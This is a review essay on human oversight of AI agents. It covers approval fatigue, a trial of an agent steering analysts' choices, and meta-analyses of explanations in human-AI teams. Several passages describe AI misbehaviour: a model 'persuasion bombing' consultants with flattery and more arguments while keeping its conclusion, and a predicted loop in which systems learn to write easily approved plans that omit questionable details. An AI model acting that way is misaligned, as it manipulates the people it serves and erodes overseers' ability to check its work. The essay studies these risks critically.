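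At a checkpoint, the person needs to see enough of the work to judge it. Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, based on interviews with 17 scientists, gives the example of a researcher who hands a data analysis to an agent. She needs to know which methods it used, which files it accessed and whether she can reproduce the results. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that an agent should finish a logical unit of work and then show all the changes together. A person can judge ten related edits to a spreadsheet more easily as a group than through ten separate requests for approval.

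Telling an agent to raise doubts may have little effect. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) examined an agent that helped people reflect on their day-to-day activities. When its instructions told it to challenge them, it did so in about 1% of its turns, the same rate as when the instructions did not mention challenges. Instructions whose results are easy to check, such as a limit on reply length, did change its behaviour. A designer might therefore do better to require a list of the two weakest assumptions in every plan than to ask an agent to be critical. Software could check that the list was there, although a person would still have to judge whether it was any good.

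If all of these measures fail, the person can try to stop the agent. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency stop switches and rollbacks may not work when agents take irreversible actions or act faster than people can follow. Before an irreversible action such as sending an email, the agent has to wait for approval or leave enough time for someone to cancel it.

In a trial reported in *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett and colleagues (2025) asked 70 clinicians to work through difficult cases with a customized version of GPT. The clinician and the AI each assessed the case, and the AI then summarized where they agreed and disagreed, with comments on each point. Clinicians scored 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when they gave theirs first, compared with 75% using conventional resources.

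The order made no significant difference, and the AI alone scored 90%, which was not significantly different from either group. Clinicians in the trial did better with this kind of exchange than without AI, but no group simply saw the AI's diagnosis, so the trial did not test whether the exchange was better than that.

### Proposals for shared reasoning

Several recent frameworks combine these features, but none of the three described here comes with an experiment to test it. *The Collaboration Gap in Human-AI Work* draws on interviews with 16 designers, developers and other practitioners, and classifies work with AI by who has to find and repair misunderstandings. In one-shot assistance, the person corrects the finished output. In weak collaboration, the person and the AI have many exchanges, but the person still has to work out what went wrong and how to fix it. In grounded collaboration,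 the AI helps expose and fix the problem.

Suppose the manager receives the wrong report, works out that the dates caused the error and writes a new request. She is doing all the repair work, even if the conversation runs to 20 messages. If the agent points out that the company's financial year starts in April and offers to change the dates, it takes on part of that work. Researchers could measure how the work is divided by recording who first identifies each misunderstanding and how long the person spends correcting it.

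Some evidence suggests that language models have difficulty with this kind of coordination. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 models on solving mazes alone and in pairs. Each model in a pair had only part of the map, so the two had to share information and agree on a route. Many models that did well alone did much worse in pairs, and some small ones failed almost completely. Pairs often did better when the stronger model started. The tests involved no people, and newer models may coordinate better.

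In the second study, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) developed a benchmark for common ground between people and AI. According to *The Collaboration Gap in Human-AI Work*, they found that AI systems often give overly long answers in one go, make only shallow attempts to establish shared understanding, and leave most of the effort to the person.

Herrera, García and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Explainers*, propose a cycle of explanation, feedback, updating and governance. For example, a bank might tell an applicant that it refused her loan because her income is low. She replies that the figure is out of date, the bank corrects it, and the system reassesses her application. If she still disagrees, the case goes to a member of staff, with a record of the exchange. Explanations also depend on who needs them, so the applicant might learn what she could change, while an auditor sees which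 data the model used. Herrera and colleagues present the cycle as a position to guide later research and do not test it.

*Rationalize* focuses on feedback and divides reasoning into eight elements: purpose, question, information, concepts, assumptions, inferences, implications and point of view. A person could, for example, mark as wrong the assumption that two causes are independent. Which elements are important depends on the work. In open-ended exploration, the person and the AI mainly need to agree on the purpose and the question. Someone evaluating a finished proposal needs to see its assumptions and consequences.

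This would give people much more precise control than accepting or rejecting an answer, if correcting an element changes the result. A model could list an assumption that had no influence on its answer and, when someone corrects it, change only the list. Researchers could test for this by correcting one assumption in each of many tasks and checking whether the conclusions change as they should.

### Analysts who followed their agent

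An agent that shares its reasoning throughout a task has more opportunities to influence the person. In October 2026, Anthropic published a randomised trial of this effect, *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls*. According to the paper, people usually assume that an agent writes the code and runs the numbers while the expert makes the important decisions.

In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 analysts to work with Claude Code on data from a fictional farming cooperative. All had experience in causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies cause and effect. They had to estimate how much an advisory programme helped farms, then recommend whether the cooperative should expand or discontinue it.

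Along the way, they made four analytical decisions, each with two defensible options. One, described in *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026), was whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar of operating costs. Another was whether to compare the two groups of farms by their productivity levels, with statistical adjustments, or by how much each group's productivity had changed over time.

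KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each decision, and that the analysts did not know this. Hidden instructions required the agent to argue honestly, leave the data intact and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The table gives the four effects that the researchers had registered as their main measures. The first is the difference of 72 percentage points between how often analysts chose an option when the agent favoured it (86%) and when the agent opposed it (14%).

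| What the researchers measured | Effect of the agent's preference | p |
|---|---|---|
| Choices on the four analytical decisions | +72 points | < 0.001 |
| Switching from a side the analyst had already taken | +53 points | < 0.001 |
| The final recommendation | +17 points | 0.069 |
| Making a recommendation that conflicted with the analyst's own estimate | +23 points | 0.110 |

The agent also had a randomly assigned preference about the final recommendation, but this had no significant effect. The agent seems to have influenced the recommendation earlier, through its preferences on the four analytical decisions. In an exploratory analysis, Herdagdelen and colleagues could predict 82% of the final recommendations from those preferences alone. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time.

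Suppose the programme raises yield per hectare by 6% but also raises costs, so that yield per dollar goes up by only 1%. If the cooperative requires an improvement of 3% or 4%, yield per hectare supports expansion and yield per dollar doesn't. Anthropic's research on how people use Claude Code describes a division of labour in which people decide what to build and the agent decides how. In this example, the choice of measure determines whether the cooperative should expand the programme, even though it looks like part of the "how".

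Afterwards, the analysts correctly recalled most of their choices, and over half felt they had contributed more to the recommendation than the agent had. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Someone reading these justifications would have been unlikely to discover the agent's influence. People's explanations after the fact can therefore be incomplete in the same way as a language model's.

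Both options were defensible, so none of this shows that the analysts chose badly. An analyst with no strong view may lose nothing by taking a reasonable suggestion. The agent also seems to have improved the work in other ways. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news article on the trial, reports serious flaws in the methods or code of 55% of the analyses done without AI and 6% of those done with it. The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 with it. The trial had other limits. KIberblick notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, and an agent without hidden instructions might argue less consistently for one side.

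The risk is greater when many people use the same agent. If two analysts each tossed a coin for all four decisions, they would agree on all four one time in 16. If their agents had the same preferences and each analyst followed those preferences 86% of the time, they would agree on any one decision 76% of the time (0.86² + 0.14²), and on all four about a third of the time. A reader might mistake their agreement for independent confirmation, which is the same error as counting overlapping evidence twice.

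According to IT之家, the researchers suggest that agents should present the strongest case for both options or ask for the person's view first. Arguments on both sides would at least show the analyst that there was a decision to make. Asking first may not be enough, since analysts who had already taken a side were far more likely to switch when the agent disagreed. Some may have switched because the agent had a good argument, and the trial cannot distinguish them from those who gave way. Recording the analyst's first answer would still be useful, because a reviewer could see which choices changed after the agent gave its view.

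Having plenty of opportunity to question an AI does not always lead it to reconsider. MIT Sloan describes research by Katherine Kellogg and colleagues on consultants who tried to check a language model's answers. When the consultants questioned its conclusion, the model first produced more supporting statistics. If they persisted, it apologised and flattered them but kept the same conclusion, then tried a wider range of arguments. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing".

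### Attention and approval fatigue

People can correct an agent only if they pay attention to what it shows them, and Mitchell and colleagues argue that current designs make this difficult. An agent produces plans, reasoning traces, tool calls and messages faster than anyone can read them. The user has to follow all this while pursuing her own goal and judging whether each action is safe. After many requests for permission, she may develop approval fatigue and stop reading them carefully.

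Suppose an agent asks for approval 200 times a week, and its user needs 30 seconds to read each request properly. That takes her 100 minutes. If the agent asks only before the ten actions that it cannot reverse, she can spend two minutes on each, for a total of 20 minutes. This depends on identifying those ten actions correctly. The choice of a productivity measure in the analysts' trial was easy to reverse, so a rule like this would not have required approval for it.

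Mitchell and colleagues think the problem grows over time. They draw on an "irony of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. As machines take over more of a job, their operators lose the practice and awareness they need to step in when something goes wrong. Someone who reviews code all day but no longer writes any may gradually get worse at finding mistakes.

They also describe a possible feedback loop in which tired users approve fluent summaries and simple plans without checking them. If developers treat these approvals as successes and train their systems on them, the systems may learn to produce plans that are easy to approve and leave out details a careful reader would question. This would happen even if no developer intended it.

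Most of this argument is a prediction. Mitchell and colleagues draw their evidence largely from other kinds of automation, users' accounts of their own experience, and studies of tasks such as essay writing. This evidence supports their concern that people lose skills and attention, but it doesn't establish how quickly this happens to people who supervise agents, or whether better displays could prevent it. They accept that better tools are part of the solution but object to relying on tools alone, because an exhausted reviewer may not benefit from a clearer explanation.

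A small study by Ma and colleagues (2026), *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, gives more direct evidence of a trade-off between delegation and understanding. Twenty professionals used the same agent on a data-science hiring test while thinking aloud. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, so they completed less. Because participants chose how much to delegate, other differences between them may explain some of this pattern.

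Mitchell and colleagues' remedies include breaks, regular practice without AI, and questions such as "What assumption does this approval rest on?" They also suggest planting known errors in an agent's work to test whether reviewers find them. The results can be used to estimate roughly how many real errors get through. If a reviewer finds 12 of 20 planted errors, her detection rate is 60%. If she also finds 6 real errors, the work probably contained about 6 / 0.6 = 10 real errors, of which she missed about 4. This estimate assumes that planted and real errors are equally hard to find. Planted errors are usually clear mistakes, so the test would not detect the kind of influence the analysts experienced, where neither option was wrong.

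A second reviewer could help with that, but only if she had not heard the same agent's arguments. Before the analysis began, an organisation could give her the question and a one-page list of options, and ask her to choose. She would not have to write code, so the organisation would keep most of the agent's gains in speed and accuracy. Where her choices differed from the analyst's, they could run the analysis both ways and see whether the recommendation changed.

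## What pooled studies find, and what people learn from explanations

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether explanations help, and many are too small to settle the question alone. A meta-analysis combines many experiments and gives more weight to the more precise ones. Some experiments measure the percentage of right answers and others measure pricing errors or quality ratings, so researchers first convert the results to a common scale. They usually use Hedges' g, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores, with a correction for small samples. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and one group averages 5 points more than another, g is about 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

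### People, AI and the two together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pools 74 papers from January 2020 to June 2023. They report 106 experiments, which give 370 effect sizes because many experiments tested several versions of a system. Every experiment measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together.

People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64, 95% interval 0.53 to 0.74). If scores follow a normal curve, the average person with AI would outscore about 74% of people without it. But people with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07), so on average the teams did not achieve complementary performance.

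This average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the team outperformed both (g = 0.46, interval 0.28 to 0.66). When the AI was better, the team did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54, interval −0.71 to −0.37). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, which used the same design and AI accuracy for different tasks.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
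|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

In every 100 hotel reviews, people changed four more of the AI's answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. With the birds, they must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. Another reason may be that skilled people are more likely to find the right answer after rejecting a wrong one, like Avery in Fok's example.

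The effect of teaming also depended on the type of task. It was negative when teams chose between fixed options (g = −0.27) and seemed positive when they created something, such as a text or an image (g = 0.19). The second estimate is based on only 34 effect sizes, and its interval runs from −0.09 to 0.48.

In more than 95% of the systems, the AI gave its input and a person then made the final decision. Only three experiments divided the task between the person and the AI in advance. Their average effect was positive (g = 0.22), but the interval, −0.42 to 0.87, is too wide to support a conclusion. The meta-analysis is therefore mostly about AI-advised decisions and can't show how well people and AI do when they divide the work.

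The AI's explanations made no significant difference to how well teams did compared with the better of the human or the AI working alone. This is weak evidence about explanations, because the experiments with them also differed from those without in their tasks, people and AI systems. A better test compares people in the same experiment who saw the same AI with and without an explanation.

### What explanations add to an AI's answer

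*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) was an early analysis that pooled results from nine articles. People did better with an AI that explained its answers than with no AI, but adding explanations to the AI's answers had no significant effect on their performance.

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, also pooled results, using 33 studies from 27 articles. All the studies involved classification, such as deciding whether a review is fake or a borrower will repay. People with AI answers and explanations did better than people without AI (g = 0.52, interval 0.28 to 0.76). They did only slightly better than people who saw the AI's answers alone (g = 0.09, interval 0.01 to 0.16, based on 7,706 participants). If people's scores had a standard deviation of 12 percentage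 points, a gain of 0.09 would be about one percentage point.

Even this estimate may be too high, because the gain from explanations was larger in studies with a higher risk of bias, meaning a greater chance that their methods distorted the result. Haag rated each study for this risk, and marked studies down if, for example, they did not explain how they assigned people to groups, or if they excluded many participants afterwards.

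| Risk of bias | Gain from explanations over AI answers alone (g) | p |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.05 | 0.38 |
| Some concerns | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| High | 0.28 | < 0.01 |

Only four of the 33 studies had a high risk of bias. Without them, the average gain falls to 0.07, and its interval (−0.01 to 0.15) includes zero. When Haag compared explained AI with no AI, the studies with a low risk of bias reported the larger effect instead, though the difference could be due to chance.

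No kind of explanation was clearly better than another. The gain was 0.11 for feature importance, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, and these differences could easily be due to chance. Haag thinks an explanation's fit with the task matters more than its type. The maze experiments support this view, since a line showing the route reduced over-reliance and written directions for the same route did not.

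Explanations can change people's decisions even when their average effect on accuracy is near zero. Haag measures the share of all decisions that people got right, so gains when the AI is right and losses when it is wrong, like those of the Chinese medical students, partly cancel out. His result shows that adding an explanation has usually made little difference to accuracy, but it doesn't show how many people the explanations persuaded.

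### Whether the averages apply to newer models

Most of the AI systems in these three meta-analyses could not hold a conversation, so a person could not ask them a question or have them reconsider an assumption. They were mainly models that classified or predicted something, and in Haag's studies the explanations mostly came from methods such as LIME.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, therefore repeated their work for generative AI, which writes text or makes images. AI agents search for new papers, select those that qualify and extract the numbers, so the analysis can update itself. By 26 October 2026, it included 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers.

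| Comparison | Mostly older AI (2024) | Generative AI (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| People with AI against the better of the two | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

The two sets of papers hardly overlap, but they show the same pattern. The loss in the second row is larger by 0.12, which could easily be chance given how uncertain both estimates are, so it does not show that teams have got worse. When Vaccaro and colleagues removed eight outlying experiments from the generative-AI data, the loss shrank to −0.20.

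The second row is also based on much less data than the first. Fewer than one in ten of the effect sizes included a measurement of the AI alone, and researchers who take that measurement may choose different tasks from those who don't. In the first row, reported gains were larger in smaller experiments, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished.

The automation also adds some uncertainty. A second AI agent, built on another company's model, rechecked 30 papers at each stage. It agreed with 90% of the decisions about abstracts and 83% of those about full papers, and found no wrong numbers in the extracted results. The researchers also checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, but they consider this a sanity check rather than a proper test of reliability.

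With generative AI, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone (p = 0.002). This contrasts with the 2024 result and would fit the idea that readers can learn something from a language model's written argument that they cannot learn from a heat map. But Vaccaro and colleagues compared different experiments and tested many features without correcting for the number of tests. They also report no such link for the stricter comparison, with whichever of the person or the AI does better alone. Dividing the work between the person and the AI was associated with better results on both comparisons, although this finding has the same weaknesses.

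The analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take months or years to appear, so most of its experiments must have used models weaker than the best ones of late 2026. Better models will probably raise the scores of people who use them. They will also make it harder for a person to improve on the AI. A team beats the AI only if the person corrects more of its answers than they spoil, which means that

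share of right answers spoiled < recovery rate × (1 − AI accuracy) / AI accuracy

Suppose a person corrects 40% of the AI's mistakes. If the AI is right 75% of the time, the team will still be more accurate than the AI alone as long as the person changes no more than 13% of its right answers to wrong ones. That limit falls to about 2% if the AI is right 95% of the time.

### What short experiments leave out

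People could get better at this with practice, but most experiments give them little chance to. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) examined how much opportunity people had to learn in each of the 74 papers from the 2024 meta-analysis. The typical study was a single session with a median of 30 cases and no practice. Only 10 of the 74 gave people the right answer after each case.

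Without that feedback, a person has no direct way to find out when the AI tends to be wrong. A radiologist might notice after several weeks that the software misses small fractures near the wrist, and start checking wrists more carefully. Someone who reads 30 scans in an hour and never learns the diagnoses cannot discover this. Berger and colleagues also cite Hullman and colleagues' argument that some experiments give too little information for even an ideal reasoner to identify the right answer. It would be unfair to blame people's biases for errors in such experiments.

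Berger and colleagues then compared the studies that gave feedback with those that didn't. The scores below compare the team with the better of the person and the AI.

| Type of study | Effect sizes | g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All studies with feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| All studies without feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Explanations and feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
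| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

Among studies with explanations, those with feedback scored 0.60 higher (interval 0 to 0.94). Among studies without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can learn from feedback how reliable the AI is. Bansal's book-review task fits this idea, since people got feedback and highlighting helped them when the AI was wrong.

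The −0.31 compares teams with the better of the person and the AI, so it does not measure how much explanations changed accuracy. The same teams might have fallen just as far short without explanations. Haag's direct comparison suggests that explanations make a small positive difference or none.

The evidence for feedback is also thin. The 24 effect sizes come from at most ten papers, and their interval includes zero. No study randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, so the studies with feedback may have differed from those without it in other ways. Berger and colleagues checked whether each feature in the original meta-analysis could explain the result, and the direction of the effect stayed the same every time. That makes the result more credible, but only an experiment that varies feedback could show that feedback causes the improvement.

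Most studies also reported only average accuracy over the whole session, which mixes people's first attempts with their later ones. Berger and colleagues had case-by-case data for three studies. In these, people gradually learned to follow a better AI when they had useful signals about its reliability, but not otherwise.

Many jobs don't provide good feedback either. A bank clerk may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays, and she never finds out whether the applicants she turned down would have repaid. The benefits of feedback in a laboratory may be hard to reproduce in such jobs. According to idw's *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams* (2026), a press release on the study, it is also an open question whether the findings apply to language models. A chatbot could tailor explanations and feedback to each person, which might make learning easier.

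Haag's meta-analysis could not detect this kind of benefit. To keep the studies comparable, he excluded 19 articles in which people got no explanation during the task, including some where the explanation came after the task, to help with the next one. The small average gain therefore applies only to explanations that people read while deciding.

### Explaining before and after the task

A practical reason to give explanations outside the task is that following them during it takes attention away from everything else, and organisations often automate work because people are already too busy to do it all. In Paleja's Minecraft experiment, information about the AI teammate seemed to distract experts from a game they already played well. Sometimes live information is also impossible to send, for example when an enemy is jamming the radio link between a drone and its operator.

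Much of the same information can reach people when they are less busy. Suppose a manager asks an agent to review 3,000 old contracts overnight. They agree that it will spend the first hour collecting the files and the second looking for expired clauses. If it finds more than 50, it will spend the third hour sorting them by cost. Otherwise, it will draft letters to the suppliers. After 45 minutes, the manager knows, without a message from the agent, that it is collecting files, why it is doing so and what it will do next. These are the three levels of information that an agent should display under Chen's model of transparency.

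A shared plan also makes later messages shorter. If the agent reports in the third hour that it is sorting clauses, the manager can infer that it found more than 50. If that surprises her, she knows what to ask about. Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues describe explanation as a way to reconcile two parties' different models of a task, so an explanation can focus on the points where the models differ.

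However, the plan can become misleading. If the contract database fails after ten minutes and the agent sends no message, the manager will still believe the work is on schedule. The agent still has to report departures from the plan, so planning reduces but does not remove the need for live information.

A debriefing can deal with events the team did not plan for. Scott Tannenbaum and Christopher Cerasoli pooled studies of debriefings among people, covering 46 samples and 2,136 participants. On average, debriefings improved performance by about 25% over a control group (d = 0.67, on a scale almost identical to Hedges' g). This effect is far larger than the one Haag found for explanations during a task, but the two are not directly comparable because people in a debriefing usually discuss their own decisions and know how the task turned out.

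In a military after-action review, team members first go over a mission separately and then discuss it together. They watch recordings, look for errors and ask whether each one came from what someone perceived, what they decided or how they carried it out. *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (Gu, Siu and colleagues, 2025) adapts this method for people who work with an AI.

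The AI version, which Gu and colleagues call after-action explanation, uses a Minecraft task in which a person and an AI have 15 minutes to build a house to a given plan. One of the two available AI teammates can gather materials and make tools but cannot place blocks, so it has to work with the person. The software records the game from both players' viewpoints and from above, and logs each change in what they are doing and carrying.

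After the game, the person can replay the videos and ask GPT-4 about the AI's behaviour, for example why it kept collecting wood when the house needed stone. GPT-4 answers from the log and a written description of how the AI works. The person and the AI then play again, so that the person can use what they have learned.

One advantage of this method over an ordinary rationale is that a researcher can check GPT-4's account of the AI that cannot place blocks against the rule that produced its behaviour. That AI follows a decision tree, a fixed set of if-then rules, and the log records which branch it was using at each moment. The other AI teammate uses a language model to choose its actions, so its log records what it did but has no comparable record of why.

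GPT-4 may still misreport a correct log. Gu and colleagues cite two projects that used language models to explain a robot's behaviour from its logs, and in both the explanations were sometimes inaccurate. Their paper presents the tool and the game but does not test whether debriefings improve teamwork. The evidence for debriefing with an AI therefore comes mainly from human teams.

After a human debriefing, everyone can remember what the group agreed, but a language-model agent will make the same mistake next time unless someone adds the lesson to its instructions or it has memory that carries over between tasks. If the manager in the sales-report example learns that "last year" was ambiguous, she can write more clearly next time, and she could also store a standing instruction to use the financial year.

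Debriefing also takes time, which the team recovers only if the work continues. If a 20-minute session saves four minutes on every later task, the team needs five tasks to make up the time.

### Learning from wrong explanations

If people learn from explanations, they may also learn from wrong ones. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Don't Be Fooled* with 160 people, in four groups of 40, who classified pictures of buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. Participants classified six pictures alone, then twelve more with or without help from GPT-4o, and then another six alone.

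The AI's answers were always right. One group saw only the answers, and another also saw correct explanations. A third saw the answers with explanations that pointed to features visible in the picture but described them in a way that fitted a different style. For example, they might read that a building was Art Deco, followed by reasons that would suit a Georgian house.

| Support during the middle stage | Correct with support | Correct afterwards, alone | Change from the first test | Score for describing the styles |
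|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 51.3% | −2.9 points | 57.2% |
| Answer only | 87.9% | 65.4% | +13.8 points | 62.4% |
| Answer and correct explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% | +13.7 points | 60.0% |
| Answer and wrong explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% | +11.2 points | 54.6% |

The results do not establish that wrong explanations impaired people's ability to do the task alone afterwards, although the abstract reports that they did. People who had seen wrong explanations scored 9 points lower in the last test than people who had seen correct ones, but this difference was not significant (p = 0.085). Most of it also existed before anyone saw an explanation. Subtracting the improvements from the final scores shows that the group with correct explanations was already about 7 points ahead in the first test. The two groups then improved by almost the same amount.

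There is better evidence that wrong explanations affected people's understanding. At the end, participants described each style in their own words, and a language model scored the descriptions for accuracy. People who had seen wrong explanations scored significantly lower than people who had seen only the AI's answers (p = 0.046), but not significantly lower than people who had seen correct explanations or had no AI.

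While people had the AI's help, those who saw wrong explanations also did worse, choosing the right style 86.0% of the time, compared with 92.5% for those who saw correct explanations (p = 0.021). The AI was always right, so anyone who accepted every answer would have scored 100%. Some people may have rejected a correct answer because they noticed that the explanation didn't fit.

The harm might be greater outside the experiment. Participants read a description of each style at the start and could reopen it during the middle stage, so they could check an explanation that looked odd. Someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject may have nothing to compare its reasons with.

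Feedback on answers can help people learn when an AI is reliable, but these results also show that it can't reveal a bad reason for a right answer. Telling participants the right answer after each picture would have confirmed that the AI was right every time, and they might have trusted its reasons more. A debriefing has the same weakness if the people involved agree on a plausible but mistaken account of why a task went well. They would need to check the reasons separately, for example against a log or a textbook.

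### Audits, appeals and fairness

The purpose of some explanations has little to do with the accuracy of the original decision. An auditor usually examines past decisions, so an explanation after the fact comes at the right time. Its value depends on how many faults it helps the auditor find. Suppose again that a bank's model turns people down because of their postcode but the explanations mention only their debts. The clerks who read them may be just as accurate as before, while the auditor misses the discrimination. Faithfulness is therefore essential in an audit, though it may matter less to someone who only wants to check one answer.

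An applicant who wants to contest a refusal needs to know what to challenge. In an invented example, a bank wrongly refuses 50 people because its income records are out of date. Perhaps 5 of them appeal and win if the letters give no reason, and perhaps 20 do if the letters state the income the bank used. An experiment that scored only the first decisions would find no benefit from the explanation, although 15 more people got their loans. Here too the explanation has to be faithful, because correcting the income would not help if the real reason was the postcode.

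Overall accuracy can also hide unfairness. Two parole boards might each get 60% of decisions right, while one makes most of its mistakes about Black candidates. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 Americans to grant or deny parole in cases based on real criminal records. They copied each criminal history across sexes and races, so that every group was equally likely to reoffend.

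Participants made some decisions alone, some with an AI's recommendation, and some with a recommendation and a chart. The chart showed how biased the AI supposedly was, which race it disadvantaged and which features contributed to the bias. The recommendations and charts were simulated, and the recommendations were right half the time. Participants were about 60% accurate in all three conditions. They rated the system's usability 75.8 out of 100 without AI and 65.2 with the chart.

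Daish and colleagues measured fairness by the gap between each participant's accuracy for different groups, regardless of which group they judged more accurately. The gaps were much smaller with the chart, and the researchers conclude that the chart made decisions fairer. But participants judged 8 cases alone, 16 with recommendations and 32 with the chart. Even an unbiased person will be more accurate for one group than another by chance, and chance has a larger effect when there are fewer cases. The last column gives the average gap that chance alone would produce for an unbiased person who is right 60% of the time.

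| Version | Cases per group | Gap between races | Gap between sexes | Gap expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 4 | 26.6 points | 24.5 points | 27 points |
| With recommendation | 8 | 16.7 points | 17.2 points | 19 points |
| With recommendation and chart | 16 | 11.1 points | 11.0 points | 14 points |

Daish and colleagues concluded from a simulation before the study that the different numbers of cases would not matter. But the gaps they found are no larger than chance would produce, and shrink at about the same rate. The chart may have made people fairer, but researchers would have to give everyone the same number of cases in each version to find out.
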